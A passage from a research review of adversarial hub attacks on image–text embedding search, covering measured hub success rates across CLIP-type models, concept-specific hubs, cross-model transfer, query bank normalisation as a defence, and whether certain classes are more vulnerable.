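| ImageBind | 48.4% | 9.2% | 87.7% | 3.0 points |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 48.5% | 9.3% | 87.7% | 2.7 points |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 2.2% | 95.9% | 2.0 points |
| AudioCLIP | 13.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |
| AudioCLIP, partly trained | 18.8% | 8.2% | 65.5% | 19.1 points |

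OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP. AudioCLIP extends CLIP to sound, and ImageBind extends it to sound and other kinds of data. On ImageBind, an adversarial hub was the top result for 21,918 captions on average, compared with 102 for the most frequent natural hub and five for an average photograph.

A single hub mostly harms the top result, because it can push the right image down by only one place. On ImageBind, the right image was among the first ten results 81.0% of the time without the hub and 79.8% with it.

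The last column shows that on four of the five models, the starting photograph made little difference to how easily it could be turned into a hub, so its class can't have mattered much either. The exception is the partly trained AudioCLIP, where the spread could come from the photographs or from chance in the optimization. These results are all white-box, and because the scores are near-perfect, a harder test might reveal differences that don't appear here.

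The hubs also ranked first for captions that the attacker had not used. On ImageBind, they did so for 94.9% of 5,000 captions from MS COCO's training set, compared with 87.7% of the captions used to make them, probably because the collection did not contain the photographs that the new captions describe, so the hubs had weaker competition.

### Searching for birds with photographs

Hubs were less dominant when the query was an image. Zhang and colleagues built a collection with one photograph of each of 200 bird species and searched it with 5,724 other bird photographs. On OpenCLIP's vision transformer, the hub was the top result for only 5.2% of queries, about three times as often as the most frequent natural hub. But it was among the first ten results for 92.3% of queries, compared with about 5% expected for a random image.

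Zhang and colleagues suspect that embeddings of a single kind of data are more compact and leave attackers less room. The "modality gap" may also contribute. CLIP-type models keep images and texts in separate clusters, so even the right photograph is some distance from its caption, and an altered image that moves towards the texts can easily end up closer to that caption. Two photographs of the same species are not separated by this gap.

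The researchers also attacked an image-search application from a tutorial by Pinecone, which sells a database for embeddings. The application uses CLIP, but its documentation does not specify the version. The hub ranked first for 11.0% of the bird queries and appeared in the top five for 45.7%.

The bird searches come closest of these experiments to measuring vulnerability by class, because every query belongs to a species. Zhang and colleagues report only averages over all species, but researchers could count how often each species' photographs retrieve the hub. With about 29 queries per species and an average top-five rate of 66%, chance alone would give the species rates a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so large differences would be detectable.

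### Hubs for a single concept

An attacker may want an image to appear only in searches for one subject. Zhang and colleagues made such hubs for five concepts on ImageBind. A language model wrote 20 captions for each concept; ten served to make the hubs and ten to test them. The table shows how often the hub appeared in searches for its own concept and in the 25,000 unrelated MS COCO searches:

| Concept | First result, own concept | First result, unrelated queries | In first ten, unrelated queries |
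|---|---|---|---|
| Olympics | 100% | 13.8% | 44.3% |
| LeBron James | 100% | 1.3% | 10.9% |
| Marilyn Monroe | 100% | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| Amazon | 100% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Spotify | 100% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The hubs captured every test caption, so the test was too easy to show whether some concepts are easier to capture than others. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that never appear in MS COCO's captions, so the collection probably held few pictures that fitted the queries. A hub for "dog" would have to compete with many real photographs of dogs.

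The concepts differed in how many unrelated searches their hubs disturbed. The rate for the Olympics was 13.8%, or about 3,450 captions, more than 30 times as many as the top natural hub captured. The paper describes this side effect as minimal, which is true of Spotify but not of the Olympics. MS COCO has many photographs of sport, so the average Olympics caption probably lies close to a large group of ordinary ones. LeBron James, the other sporting concept, comes second, as this explanation would predict. The researchers tested these hubs only on ImageBind, so the order may not hold on another model.

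In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) attacked nine text-retrieval models, focusing on queries about a single concept. Susceptibility varied substantially between the models and correlated with how concentrated each model's embeddings were. This may be because, in the formula for average similarity, ‖q̄‖ is close to 1 when the query embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, so a single passage can be near all of them.

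### Defences against natural hubs

Query bank normalisation, a defence against natural hubs, lowers the score of any item that is similar to too many queries. The search engine keeps a bank of typical queries and records each item's similarities p₁ to p_K with the K queries in the bank that are closest to it. When a suspected hub comes first in a search, the engine replaces every item's similarity s with

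$$\eta = \frac{e^{\beta s}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta p_j}}$$

where β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose β is 10, K is 3 and a hub has a similarity of 0.40 both with the user's query and with its three closest queries in the bank. Its new score is e⁴/(3e⁴), or 0.33. If the right picture has a similarity of 0.35 with the query but only 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with its closest queries in the bank, its new score is about 2.6, and it moves ahead of the hub.

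This worked well against hubs aimed at all queries. On ImageBind, the share of queries for which the hub ranked first fell from 87.7% to zero, and ordinary searches became slightly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also tried to make hubs that were close to the users' queries but far from the bank. These failed because the queries and the bank's captions were too alike. However, the defence protects only against images that were in the collection when the engine last computed the bank similarities.

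Hubs for a single concept mostly escaped the defence because the bank contained no queries about that concept. For four of the five concepts, the hubs still captured 100% of their own queries, while for Olympics the rate fell to 93.4%. The Olympics hubs had been close to many ordinary captions, which would make them easier for the defence to recognise. Olympics was slightly harder to capture under this defence, but the difference depends as much on which queries were in the bank as on the concept.

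*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) presents a tool for detecting attacks. It flags, among other things, items returned unusually often for queries of a different type, such as images returned for text queries. It might miss a hub for a rare concept if the test queries seldom mention that concept.

### Transfer between embedding models

Hubs made on OpenCLIP's vision transformer ranked first for 87.8% of captions when tested on ImageBind, the same rate as on the model they were made for. But this is barely a transfer between different models, because ImageBind adds other kinds of data to an otherwise unchanged version of CLIP, and the two models' accuracies without a hub differ by 0.1 points.

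Hubs made on the ResNet-50 version of OpenCLIP ranked first for only 0.3% of captions on the partly trained AudioCLIP, which its developers had built by retraining a CLIP model of the same design. The hubs' median rank was about 416 among 5,001 images. A randomly placed image would have a median rank of about 2,500, so the alteration kept some of its effect, but not enough to matter to a user. Transfer failed for most other combinations of models, and the paper does not give figures for them. Zhang and colleagues optimised each hub for one model and did not try to make it transfer.

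Attacks designed to transfer between image–text models do better, but they usually aim to separate an image from its own caption. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) measures the share of originally correct matches that drop out of the top results, so errors the model made before the attack don't count as successes. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) finds that the same attack's success depends on the pair of surrogate and victim models. Both papers report their main results by model. No study of transferred attacks on embedding-based image search appears to have published success rates by image category.

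### A single text that matches most images

A hub can also be a text. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai looked for one string of words that CLIP-type models would score as a good caption for almost any photograph. The strings they found are gibberish, though many contain "photo" or "photographer". They then added one such text to MS COCO's captions and searched the captions with images. The table also shows how often the model scored the hub text above a caption written by a person for the same image:

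| Model | Correct first result, no hub | Correct first result, one hub text | Hub text beats human caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.5% | 44.2% | 78.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 57.0% | 52.4% | 67.7% |
| AltCLIP | 57.9% | 50.4% | 52.1% |
| LAION CLIP ViT-g/14 | 64.7% | 59.7% | 58.2% |
| SigLIP-2 | 69.4% | 54.2% | not given |
| DFN5B-CLIP ViT-H/14 (378 pixels) | 70.4% | 41.1% | 90.0% |

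Adding a random caption instead had no effect on CLIP ViT-B/32. The most accurate model in the table lost the most, so a model that searches better is not necessarily more resistant.

A hub text can beat the human caption on 78.6% of images and still reduce accuracy by only 6.3 points. In a search, it has to beat every caption in the collection, including the best of the image's five. It also doesn't lower accuracy on images where the first result was already wrong.

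Deguchi and colleagues found a separate hub text for each model and did not test one model's text on another. The recurring word "photo" may reflect a shared weakness, perhaps from similar training data, but it is not evidence that hub texts transfer between models. On CLIP ViT-B/32, the hub text's embedding had moved out of the cluster of text embeddings and towards the centre of the image embeddings. This supports the idea that a hub gains its advantage by crossing the modality gap.

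### Hubs and vulnerable classes

A high k-occurrence shows that many queries retrieve an item, but not which queries. On ImageBind, the adversarial hub captured about 88% of the captions. If the captions fell into ten equally large categories, the hub might capture 88% of each, or all of eight categories and 40% of the other two. Its k-occurrence would be the same in both cases, but only in the second would some categories be safer than others. Uneven exposure among items and queries therefore does not show that some classes are more vulnerable than others, and neither do the vulnerable pairs in hashing.

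Hubs resemble destination classes more closely when CLIP is used as a classifier. CLIP can classify an image by choosing the class name whose embedding is most similar to the image's, so the class names are the items and the images are the queries. The 1-occurrence of a name is then the number of images that the model assigns to that class. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* that some names can become such hubs, although they distinguish these "prediction hubs" from hubs among neighbours.

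The cause was a correction to the model, not an attack. The correction moves all image embeddings towards the texts and all text embeddings towards the images. Let g be the difference between the average image and the average text, t_c the embedding of the name of class c, and α the strength of the correction. Before the vectors are rescaled, the only part of the change in score that differs between classes is

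$$-\alpha\, \langle g, t_c \rangle$$

This term is the same for every image, so a strong correction favours the same class names throughout. Sato and colleagues compared the term with the number of correctly classified images that the correction moved to each class, and found rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.84 on ten datasets. The term predicts fairly well which classes receive the errors, but not which classes lose the most images, because that also depends on how narrowly each image was classified correctly before the correction.

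Breaking down the results for adversarial hubs by source category may take little new work. Researchers could group the 25,000 captions by MS COCO's 80 object labels and measure the share of each group that a hub captures. Repeating this with hubs that transfer to a substantially different model would show whether the same categories are vulnerable on both models.
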